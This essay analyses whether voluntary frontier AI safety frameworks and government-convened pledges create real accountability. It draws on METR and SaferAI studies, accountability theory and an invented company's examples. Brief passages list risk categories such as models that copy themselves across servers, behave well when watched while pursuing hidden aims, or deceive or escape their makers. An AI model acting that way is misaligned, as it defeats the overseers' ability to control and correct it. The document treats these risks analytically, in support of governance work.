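# Answerability without enforcement in voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

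## What have AI companies promised, and to whom?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed. Many of these companies have also made public pledges about AI safety, usually at the invitation of a government. Both the frameworks and the pledges began as voluntary. The companies have told the public and several governments what they will do, and people expect an explanation if a company does something else, but for the most part nobody can punish it.

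The frameworks apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 may no longer count. Because these models are general-purpose, a single one can draft letters, write software and answer questions about virology, and its maker cannot remove a dangerous ability by marketing the model for a harmless use.

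The fullest comparison of frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. According to METR, three dangers come up most often: a model could help someone build a biological weapon, help someone attack computer systems, or speed up AI research by doing the work of expert researchers. Some companies add others, such as models that copy themselves from server to server, or that behave well when observed while secretly pursuing different aims. The framework from Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, covers harms that are serious but far less severe than a pandemic: malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

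### How a framework works

Under most frameworks, a company must have stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could copy and run them. Others limit what users can get out of the model. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing the model if the required safeguards are not ready.

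Larkfield, an invented company, has a new model called L4. Its framework sets a threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it gives real help to someone with an ordinary science degree who wants to make a known pathogen. Before release, Larkfield recruits fifty people with such degrees and gives them planning tasks that use harmless stand-ins for the pathogen. Half may use L4 and half have only a web search. The L4 group does far better, so the model has crossed the threshold. Larkfield now needs a filter that blocks dangerous requests and tighter control over who can access the weights. The weights are already secure, but hired testers get past the filter in two afternoons, so Larkfield delays the release. Seven weeks later, the same testers can't get past a rebuilt filter. Larkfield releases L4 with a system card, the document in which a company describes a model's tests and safeguards.

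Larkfield kept its promises at every step, but it also made every judgment itself. It set the threshold, designed the test, decided what "far better" meant, approved the filter and ended its own pause. Readers of the system card learn only what Larkfield chose to disclose about those decisions.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI set its "High" level for biology and chemistry at meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needed safeguards before release. The "Critical" level included models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI required safeguards for these even during development. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had similar levels. The first was significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and the second was substantial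 help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The number was the same in its March 2025 edition. The count depends somewhat on what qualifies as a framework, since METR noted in a footnote to the March edition that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but left both off the list.

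Not all twelve have the full if-then structure. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, each one more than in March. Only six companies appear on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere appears on none. All twelve had something that METR could file under "accountability", but that is a low bar, because METR uses the heading for *intentions* to set up internal or external oversight.

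A company posts its framework on its website for anyone to read, and the promises in it have no obvious addressee. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but most frameworks began without that legal requirement.

### The voluntary commitments

The pledges are different in this respect, because a government or some other convener was usually in the room. These are the main ones:

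| Commitment | Who made it | What they promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; others joined later | Test models before release, with outside experts among the testers; protect weights; report abilities and limits publicly; help users recognise AI-made content | Nobody |
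| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 governments wrote it for developers to follow; no company signed at the launch | Eleven actions, including risk assessment, public reporting and security | Nobody at first; since 2025 the OECD collects companies' own reports |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, then four more | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Nobody |
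| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits, board oversight | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine companies and nine governments, on the Dutch government's list | Disclose abilities and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; maintain means of shutting models down | No named body; a general reference to national authorities |
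| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Contributors from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten broad principles, among them prudence at the frontier and human accountability | Nobody |

The 2023 White House commitments set the pattern for voluntary promises by AI companies. Their promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. For the Hiroshima code, three months later, governments instead wrote the text and invited developers to follow it, so there was no list of firms that could be held to it. The G7 promised to work with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, on ways of monitoring compliance, and a reporting scheme opened in February 2025 in which companies answer a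 questionnaire about their own practices.

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, including all twelve on METR's list. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also agreed that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies further agreed to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in checking that a company follows its framework. This commitment is qualified by the words "if at all", so a company could meet it by explaining that no outsider takes part.

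The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 2026 is a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four points as controls on the models, monitoring inside the company, independent audits and oversight by the board, with room for federal legislation later. "Morally binding" is an odd phrase for an agreement with a president, who also has legal means of binding companies. Two days after the signing, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* called the safeguards sensible but objected that the accord compels no company to adopt them. It objected partly to the wording,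 arguing that a pledge resting on "believe" and "should" would not slow anyone down.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since attached dates to the accord, starting with the hiring of an auditor by 31 December, and that the pledges remain voluntary. (Elon Musk's firm appears as SpaceX in Stan's list of signatories and as xAI in Duball's.) The accord is still unusual among the six because it gives a particular outsider the job of examining each company, although the company itself hires that outsider.

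The Paris Call came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November. Its terms are in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and as fits existing practices. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

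In one passage that sounds much stronger, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, overseen by the national authorities that set or recognise those standards. This commitment depends on national law for its force. In a country without such standards there is nothing to comply with, and the declaration contains no penalty and creates no body to check on the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. It also notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories. The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion but did not sign.

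Published versions of the Paris call differ in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The version from Canada, itself a signatory, names three urgent priorities: transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include a fourth, verification, which is the most relevant to the question of who will check compliance.

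It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that runs discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks afterwards. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants who contributed, and adds that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". A company that only helped draft the principles has arguably promised less than one that signed them.

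The principles are broad. One of the ten listed in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) is that "power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Each comes with practical implications, for example that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about health or justice. There are no penalties, and no body checks whether companies live up to the text. Thesis9 sees its value in giving campaigners, journalists and regulators something they can quote back at a company.

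### Answerability and enforcement

That last point depends on the difference between answerability and enforcement, which the ordinary word "accountable" blurs. Answerability is the duty to inform others about one's conduct and to justify it. Enforcement is the power to penalize someone whose conduct or justification is found wanting. In court, a defendant must give an account of his conduct and the judge can fine him if it is a bad one, but answerability can also exist without enforcement.

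Suppose that a company that signed the Paris Call releases a new model next spring and discloses nothing about its known risks. The Dutch government signed the same declaration, so its officials can point to the sentence on disclosure and ask the company why it said nothing. The company owes them a reply because it made the promise in public. Perhaps it answers that the details would have helped attackers, and the officials find this a poor excuse because a summary would not have. The company has been answerable to them, but they can do nothing more under the declaration, which provides for no fine, no right to inspect the model and no procedure for removing the company from the list of signatories.

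In this example, it is at least clear who may ask the question. Political scientists call that person or body the account-holder, meaning the one who is owed an account and judges it. Publishing a framework on a company website does not in itself create an account-holder. A customer, an employee, a journalist or a minister can each ask Larkfield why it ended its pause after seven weeks, and Larkfield can decide which of them to answer.

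An AI company may still suffer for breaking a promise that sets no penalty. The press could report it, a large customer could leave, or a regulator could find that an existing law applies. These consequences come from outside the pledge, and the company can face them without ever having to justify its conduct. For example, a customer can cancel a contract without asking for reasons.

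## Which kinds of accountability are there, and how can we tell whether one works?

Political scientists disagree about whether the Dutch officials held a company to account when they could question it but not punish it. They also disagree about whether a customer holds a company to account by cancelling a contract without explanation. Voluntary pledges produce hardly any accountability under a strict definition, but a loose definition would credit any company that publishes information about itself with some accountability.

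### Explaining, judging and paying

The political scientist Andreas Schedler distinguished answerability from enforcement in his 1999 essay *Conceptualizing Accountability*. He thought accountability usually involves information, justification and punishment, in varying strengths and combinations, but that an act can still count as accountability when one or even two of them are missing.

The customer and the officials both qualify by this standard. Unfortunately, so does a company that posts a table of test results and then refuses to discuss it, because it has supplied information. Almost any company that publishes anything would be accountable in this sense.

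*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about public bodies in the European Union, gives a tighter definition. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, Bovens's word for the account-holder. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

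The explanation has to go to a particular forum, and the actor has to feel bound to give it. Publishing documents to the general public is therefore not enough, since nobody in particular has to read them or ask about them. Bovens doesn't require the obligation to be legal. It can be informal, or an organisation can take it on itself, such as by volunteering for an audit. An AI company's pledge could therefore create accountability in his sense, provided somebody is in a position to question the company about it.

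Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because without them the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because of officials like ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies but in many countries cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman can still often get a wrong corrected by exposing it, which leads parliament to press the minister and the minister to press the agency. Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence, and gives the example of how it ruined the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism.

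### Seven mechanisms

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) lists seven mechanisms for restraining powerful organisations when there is no world electorate to vote them out. Keohane's earlier list, in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, had eight, including elections. The 2005 list suits AI companies better because they have no voters either.

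Four of the seven rely mainly on delegation, meaning that the account-holder has entrusted the other party with power or money, or enforces the duties that come with it:

- In hierarchical accountability, superiors judge subordinates within an organisation, and a subordinate can lose pay, responsibilities or the job.
- In supervisory accountability, one organisation oversees another, as governments oversee the World Bank through its executive board. The cost is less freedom to act, or loss of office for the person in charge.
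- In fiscal accountability, a funder can demand reports from the body it funds and cut the budget.
- In legal accountability, a court decides whether someone obeyed the rules, and the penalties range from limits on authority to criminal punishment.

Market, peer and public reputational accountability involve participation instead. In market accountability, investors can charge more for capital or withhold it, and consumers can stop buying. In peer accountability, other organisations of the same kind can refuse to cooperate with one they distrust. In public reputational accountability, an organisation answers to its peers and a diffuse public, and can lose prestige or self-esteem. Reputation plays some part in all seven kinds, so Grant and Keohane mean this last category mainly for cases where reputation has to work without the other six.

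Delegation and participation differ on who has the right to judge. Under delegation, the World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, while under participation it answers to the poor people whose lives its projects change. The Bank can satisfy the governments completely while ignoring the people its projects affect. In *Accountability in World Politics*, Keohane (2006) calls accountability to the governments internal and accountability to the affected people external, and argues that external accountability matters most morally.

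An AI company's decisions can affect far more people than those who gave it power. Larkfield's shareholders entrusted it with their money, but nobody entrusted it with deciding whether the world should have a model that might help someone make a pathogen. The people a mistake could hurt include nearly everyone, which is too many to form an account-holder. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to give people a right to take part in a decision, anyone who buys petrol could join the oil-producing countries' deliberations.

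Grant and Keohane also saw little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders. States can supervise and prosecute the firms they charter, but at the global level Grant and Keohane found only market and reputational pressure on firms. They judged this pressure stronger on firms with a brand to protect. In the late 1990s activists attacked Nike over sweatshop labour at its contractors, although Nike had not necessarily broken any law. By the same reasoning, a developer with a famous chatbot should face more of this pressure than one that sells mainly to businesses, as Cohere does.

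All seven mechanisms work after someone has acted, when others find out, judge and respond. Grant and Keohane contrast this with checks and balances, under which several bodies with different interests must agree to a decision before it takes effect. The American president's veto is a check on Congress, whereas impeachment holds a president accountable for what he has already done. Requiring a regulator to approve Larkfield's models before release would be a check, while an inquiry after the release would be a form of accountability.

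Accountability can influence a decision in advance, because people who expect a penalty may behave better. With catastrophic risks, most of its value has to come from this effect, because a penalty imposed after a pandemic does nothing for the people who died in it.

### Does pressure count if nobody owes an answer?

The legal scholar Richard Stewart objected to three of the seven kinds of accountability. In *Accountability and the Discontents of Globalization* (2006), a discussion draft for a New York University seminar, he argued that "accountability" had become a slogan for whatever reform its user favoured. He wanted to keep the word for arrangements in which a specified account-holder has a right to demand an account from a specified party, evaluate that party's conduct, and impose sanctions or obtain some other remedy. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability meet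 this definition, as do elections, but market, peer and reputational pressure generally do not.

Stewart argues that markets involve no process of holding anyone to account, because a dissatisfied customer usually just switches supplier. He thinks even calling the lost business a sanction is a stretch. A customer may complain before leaving, but the seller need not reply. Reputation involves no fixed relationship between a company and the people who form opinions of it, and none of those people can insist on an explanation. Peer pressure is usually just as informal, but Stewart makes an exception for bodies with formal procedures, such as the disciplinary tribunals that can punish doctors and lawyers.

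Stewart treats transparency the same way. A duty to publish information, or even to give reasons, counts as accountability only if some authority can review the reasons and provide a remedy when they are bad. He said these softer influences may be powerful, but he wanted a separate name for them. *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart, 2014) keeps the distinction, with accountability mechanisms in one category and "other regard promoting measures" in another.

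The objection lands, I think, on Grant and Keohane's own definition, which includes a *right* to hold others to a set of standards.

Newspaper readers have no such right over Nike. Keohane's 2006 article avoids the problem with a looser definition, in which the account-holder demands a report and can impose costs.

Keohane replied to Stewart in *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop* (2006). He agreed that people had stretched the word "accountability" too far, and he conceded that market, peer and reputational pressure typically lack the entitlements Stewart described. But he argued that a definition can only be more or less useful, not correct. He preferred to speak of "specific" accountability where the entitlements exist and "diffuse" accountability where they do not. He called this part of the disagreement "not very important substantively".

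Keohane cared more about Stewart's sharp dividing line. He sees the underlying difference as one of power, which varies by degree with how much the account-holder can do to the other party by giving or withholding resources. At the strong end, a supervisor can remove someone from office. Diffuse pressure normally constrains people without removing them, but a supervisor may be weak, and a ruined reputation may leave an organisation helpless. Keohane's example is the tenured professor, whom peer review and reputation restrain more effectively than any supervisor or funder does. Someone who classes peer pressure as one of the "other measures" may never check whether it is the stronger constraint.

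Keohane has the better argument for judging whether a broken promise has consequences, because that depends on what happens to the company, not on anyone's formal rights. Stewart's distinction is still worth keeping because an account-holder with a right to an answer can make a company disclose facts it would rather keep private, while a newspaper has to work with what it can find.

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Fox (2007) doubts that publishing information leads to accountability by itself, since exposure works through shame and some institutions are shameless. He distinguishes clear transparency, which reveals how an institution actually behaves, from opaque transparency, which releases information that does not. He also distinguishes soft accountability, where an institution has to answer for its conduct, from hard accountability, where it can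 also face sanctions.

Fox's "soft" accountability lacks the power to punish, while Keohane's "diffuse" accountability lacks a duty to answer. The Dutch officials have soft accountability, because the company owes them an answer but they cannot punish it. The departing customer exercises diffuse accountability, because he can hurt the company even though it doesn't have to answer him. A voluntary pledge can have both problems if the people entitled to question the company have no power over it and those who could punish it never ask for an explanation.

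### A test with five links

The authors disagree about the word more than about the parts. Arranged in order, the parts make a test of whether a mechanism operates on a company that has made a promise:

1. **A clear standard:** outsiders can tell what would count as breaking the promise.
2. **Information:** the account-holder can find out what the company did.
3. **Someone who judges:** an identifiable person or group compares the conduct with the promise and reaches a view.
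4. **A cost:** that view can lead to something the company would want to avoid.
5. **A change in conduct:** the company keeps the promise, or repairs the breach, when it otherwise would not have.

None of the works cited gives exactly this list. Grant and Keohane include standards, judgement and sanctions in their definition, and regard information as crucial to every form of accountability. A change in conduct is on the list because the purpose of accountability, for Keohane, is to prevent abuses of power. The items form a chain, so a mechanism fails if any is missing.

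A standard is necessary for judging whether anyone enforces a *promise*. If nobody can tell whether Larkfield broke its word, a customer who leaves is reacting to something else. Stewart's draft contains an objection to including a standard, and the objection is right about accountability in general. Voters do not have to apply a standard, and neither do employers who can dismiss staff at will. A fixed standard can even weaken accountability if a boss must prove a breach through formal procedures before acting.

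Disclosure can fail by giving people too much information as well as too little. Stewart warns that reams of undigested documents may do little for public debate, and a four-hundred-page system card could make the one test result that matters hard to find.

Judges can also be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, an oil installation, in the North Sea, alleging that it held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's original figures. In this case, which Grant and Keohane use to illustrate peer accountability, Shell was judged and heavily penalised on the basis of a wrong estimate. If firms are penalised regardless of what they did, they have less reason to behave well.

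For accountability to work, a penalty only has to be possible. Bovens makes the same point about sanctions, and it follows from how deterrence works, since a penalty that everyone believes in may never have to be imposed. Keohane reasons similarly about the European Commission, whose proposals nearly always pass unchanged. That might mean nobody scrutinises them, or that the Commission listens beforehand and proposes only what will pass. Likewise, a company that has never been penalised for breaking a promise may be one that nobody can penalise, or it may be keeping its promises because it fears a penalty. We can't tell which from the record of penalties alone.

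An accountability mechanism works only if it moves a company's conduct closer to what the company promised. If critics attack a company for missing a deadline, it might respond by deleting the deadline from its framework. That response is a change, but it weakens the promise and doesn't improve the company's behaviour.

The test has no link for explanation, which Schedler and Bovens put at the centre of accountability. A mechanism can work without it. If enough customers leave and the company works out why, for example, it may correct its behaviour without explaining itself to anyone. The table below has a separate column for whether the company owes anyone an answer.

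### Larkfield publishes late

Larkfield promises in its framework to publish a system card with every release. It releases a new model, L5, on 3 March but doesn't publish the card until 3 April. The chief executive has brought the launch forward to beat a rival, and the safety team hasn't finished writing the card. For a month, customers use L5 without seeing the results of its safety tests.

A researcher who keeps a public list of system cards noticed the gap within a week, and a newspaper ran a critical story. Larkfield told the reporter that the card had taken longer than planned. In September it released L6, and this time the card came out on the same day.

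| Mechanism | Who could judge | Does anyone owe them an answer? | What happens | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The chief executive, over his staff | Yes, the staff do | He chose the launch date himself and blames nobody | Someone who judges |
| Supervisory | A government agency | No; no agency oversees system cards in Larkfield's country | Nothing | Someone who judges |
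| Fiscal | A public fund that gave Larkfield a research grant | Yes, but only for how Larkfield spends the grant | The fund checks the accounts and finds them in order | A clear standard: the grant has no terms about system cards |
| Legal | A court | Only if someone brings a claim | No statute or contract there covers the card, and nobody sues | A clear standard that a court could apply |
| Market | Customers and investors | No, though a large customer can ask | A bank asks, dislikes the reply, and renews because L5 suits it | A cost |
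| Peer | Rival developers | No | Rivals notice, keep quiet and go on cooperating with Larkfield | Someone who judges |
| Public reputational | Journalists, researchers and their readers | No, though a refusal to comment looks bad | The story embarrasses Larkfield, and the next card is on time | Perhaps nowhere; the cause of the change is uncertain |

Whether hierarchical accountability works depends on who caused the delay. If a careless manager had caused it against the chief executive's wishes, it might have worked well. The manager would have had to explain himself and would have lost some of his bonus, and the next card would have been on time. But the breach began with the chief executive. The board could question him, but directors answer to shareholders, who may be pleased that L5 beat its rival to market. Larkfield's internal accountability may function properly and still push its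 staff to launch early.

Only the newspaper story plausibly worked, and even that is hard to establish. L6 was a small update, and most of its card repeated the text for L5, so the card might have been on time anyway. Larkfield might also have hired more writers in March, before the story appeared. Several punctual cards in a row would be better evidence, especially if one of them was for a rushed launch. So would a comparison with similar companies that published late but got no bad press. The best evidence would be a dated internal record showing that the company made a decision because of the story, but outsiders rarely see such records.

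Testing the mechanisms one at a time can also understate what they do together. Bovens's ombudsman, for example, exposes a failing and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. Suppose the bank's lawyers read the newspaper story and, when the contract is next renewed, add a clause entitling the bank to a refund if a system card is late. The journalist had no power over Larkfield, and the bank had not been monitoring it. If another card were late, the bank would have a clear standard, a right to an answer and a claim it could take to court.

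## Are the promises written so that an outsider could tell if they were broken?

Anyone could tell that Larkfield had broken its promise when it published L5's system card a month late, because it had promised a specific document at a specific time. Real frameworks contain a few promises like that, but their central promises, about how dangerous a model may become and what the company will do about it, are much harder to check.

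In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, graded all twelve frameworks on METR's list. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

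The researchers scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations from the framework, their reasons and a suggested improvement. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

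Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The other seven companies scored 18% or less, with Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best-scoring framework on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Copying the best on every criterion |
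|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and airlines. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas some of the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is outside the five that the researchers count as frontier developers. That may be because a company with weaker models can promise a lot with little chance of having to deliver it.

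These totals do not measure how easy a framework is to check, because many of the criteria assess how thorough the company's plan is. For example, nine of the twelve frameworks score zero for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, but that is an omission and has little to do with clear wording. A framework containing only the sentence "We will publish a system card on the day of every release" would score close to zero, yet anyone could tell if the company broke that promise. The detailed findings on wording are more useful here than the ranking.

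### Where the wording gives way

Most capability thresholds depend on adjectives. Eight of the twelve frameworks score 10% or less for numerical thresholds. A typical phrase is "meaningful uplift", where uplift means the extra help a model gives someone. Suppose people using web search complete 20% of the planning tasks in Larkfield's biology test, and people using L4 complete 35%. Larkfield could call the 15-point difference meaningful or not without breaking a promise worded this way.

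A few companies give numbers. xAI's framework mentions more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures describe the size of the disaster, but no framework states what probability of it the company would accept. An outsider could therefore use the figures to show that a company had gone too far only after the disaster had happened.

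The standards for safeguards are even vaguer. No company scores above 10% for setting a measurable standard, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a filter may succeed. Without such a standard, no outsider could have objected if Larkfield had released L4 with a filter that testers could bypass in two weeks.

In Stelling and colleagues' grading, no company gets more than 50% for a clear and binding commitment to stop. xAI, one of the four that reach 50%, says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI cannot break that promise, because "may" leaves it free to choose whether to shut the system down.

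Other promises concern safeguards that don't exist yet. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework listed detailed measures for the models of the time but did not define the protection needed at the level after next. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for models that might deceive or escape their makers. The median score for measures against this kind of risk is 6%. A company could break a promise to research safeguards only by doing no research, and an outsider cannot tell how much would be enough.

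Several frameworks measure risk against rivals. Meta's top threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model as dangerous as one already on the market might not cross it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had an escape clause, a provision that lets a company relax its own requirements, usually because a rival has not met them. An outsider checking these promises would need to know what the rivals' models can do and how well the rivals guard them, as well as the same facts about the company itself. These clauses also mean that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops too.

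On the question of who decides, the frameworks do better. Ten of the twelve score at least 50% for setting out how the company chooses whether to go ahead. What most of them lack is somebody independent who can say no. Seven score zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic describes in any detail a senior officer responsible for risk. OpenAI has an internal safety group that makes recommendations, but its leadership can decide without the group. (A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and Naver also gives its board or a risk committee the last word.)

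A veto would help outsiders because it sets a simple rule that the company cannot launch a model without the veto holder's consent. Launching without that consent is a breach, whatever anyone thinks of the model. If a framework says only that the chief executive judges whether the safeguards are adequate, any decision he makes complies with it.

The study has weaknesses. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the researchers had scored. Companies also get credit for having a process, whether or not it is any good, so a threshold set far too high would still earn marks.

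The main limitation is that the researchers scored documents, not conduct, so a careful company with a thin framework would score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. The scores therefore can't show which companies are safe. This matters less here, because whether an outsider could recognise a breach depends on what the company wrote and on who holds the evidence.

### Three clauses and the evidence for a breach

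Google DeepMind promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, so an outsider checking that promise has to know when a model has reached it. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As METR quotes it, a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company would break its promise if a model gave that much help and the company treated it as though it did not.

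Someone would need the reference scenarios, the results of tests based on them, and an estimate of the expected harm to prove the breach. Google DeepMind chooses the scenarios, holds its own test results and makes the estimate. A university could run a trial like Larkfield's with fifty volunteers on the public version of the model and find a large effect. Google DeepMind could reply that the university's tasks were easier than its scenarios, and the university could not show otherwise unless the company had published them. The university also could not test the model as it was before the company added safeguards.

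OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 2025) has the bluntest instruction of the three. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This clause became relevant in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. The next day it announced stricter security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, rather than all development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes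 a plan to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI believed that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

An outsider who has only the announcements can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI could argue that the clause did not apply in August, when Critical ability was only a possibility. It could also argue that it had already specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, which is enough to end the halt under the clause, although the framework separately requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Evidence of a breach would be a record showing that Astra had reached the threshold and that training continued even though no Critical standard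 existed yet. OpenAI holds the training logs and knows when it settled the standard.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* anticipated part of this problem. It pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities, objected that the text does not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That conclusion is too harsh on the halt clause, since an outsider can at least tell from it what to ask for. It is fair about the rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because the company decides what is sufficient.

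A checker also has to establish which text applied on which day. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August, after the first announcement about Astra but before its release, that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets legal requirements. That document warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

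Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its rivals. The promise, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, applies when the company has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to get one. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

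A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The second test requires a judgement about how fast progress would have been without the AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July, and acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

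Proving a breach would therefore require showing how Anthropic assessed its own model, what it knew about its competitors, what it believed about its lead, and that it carried on without a strong argument for safety. Anthropic holds most of this information, but the facts about competitors' unreleased models are known inside those companies. Showing that Anthropic was wrong about its lead would not prove a breach, because the duty depends on what it believed. The most likely witness is an employee. The policy requires the company to share unredacted risk reports, its periodic judgements of overall risk, with at least 200 staff, and lets staff report breaches anonymously.

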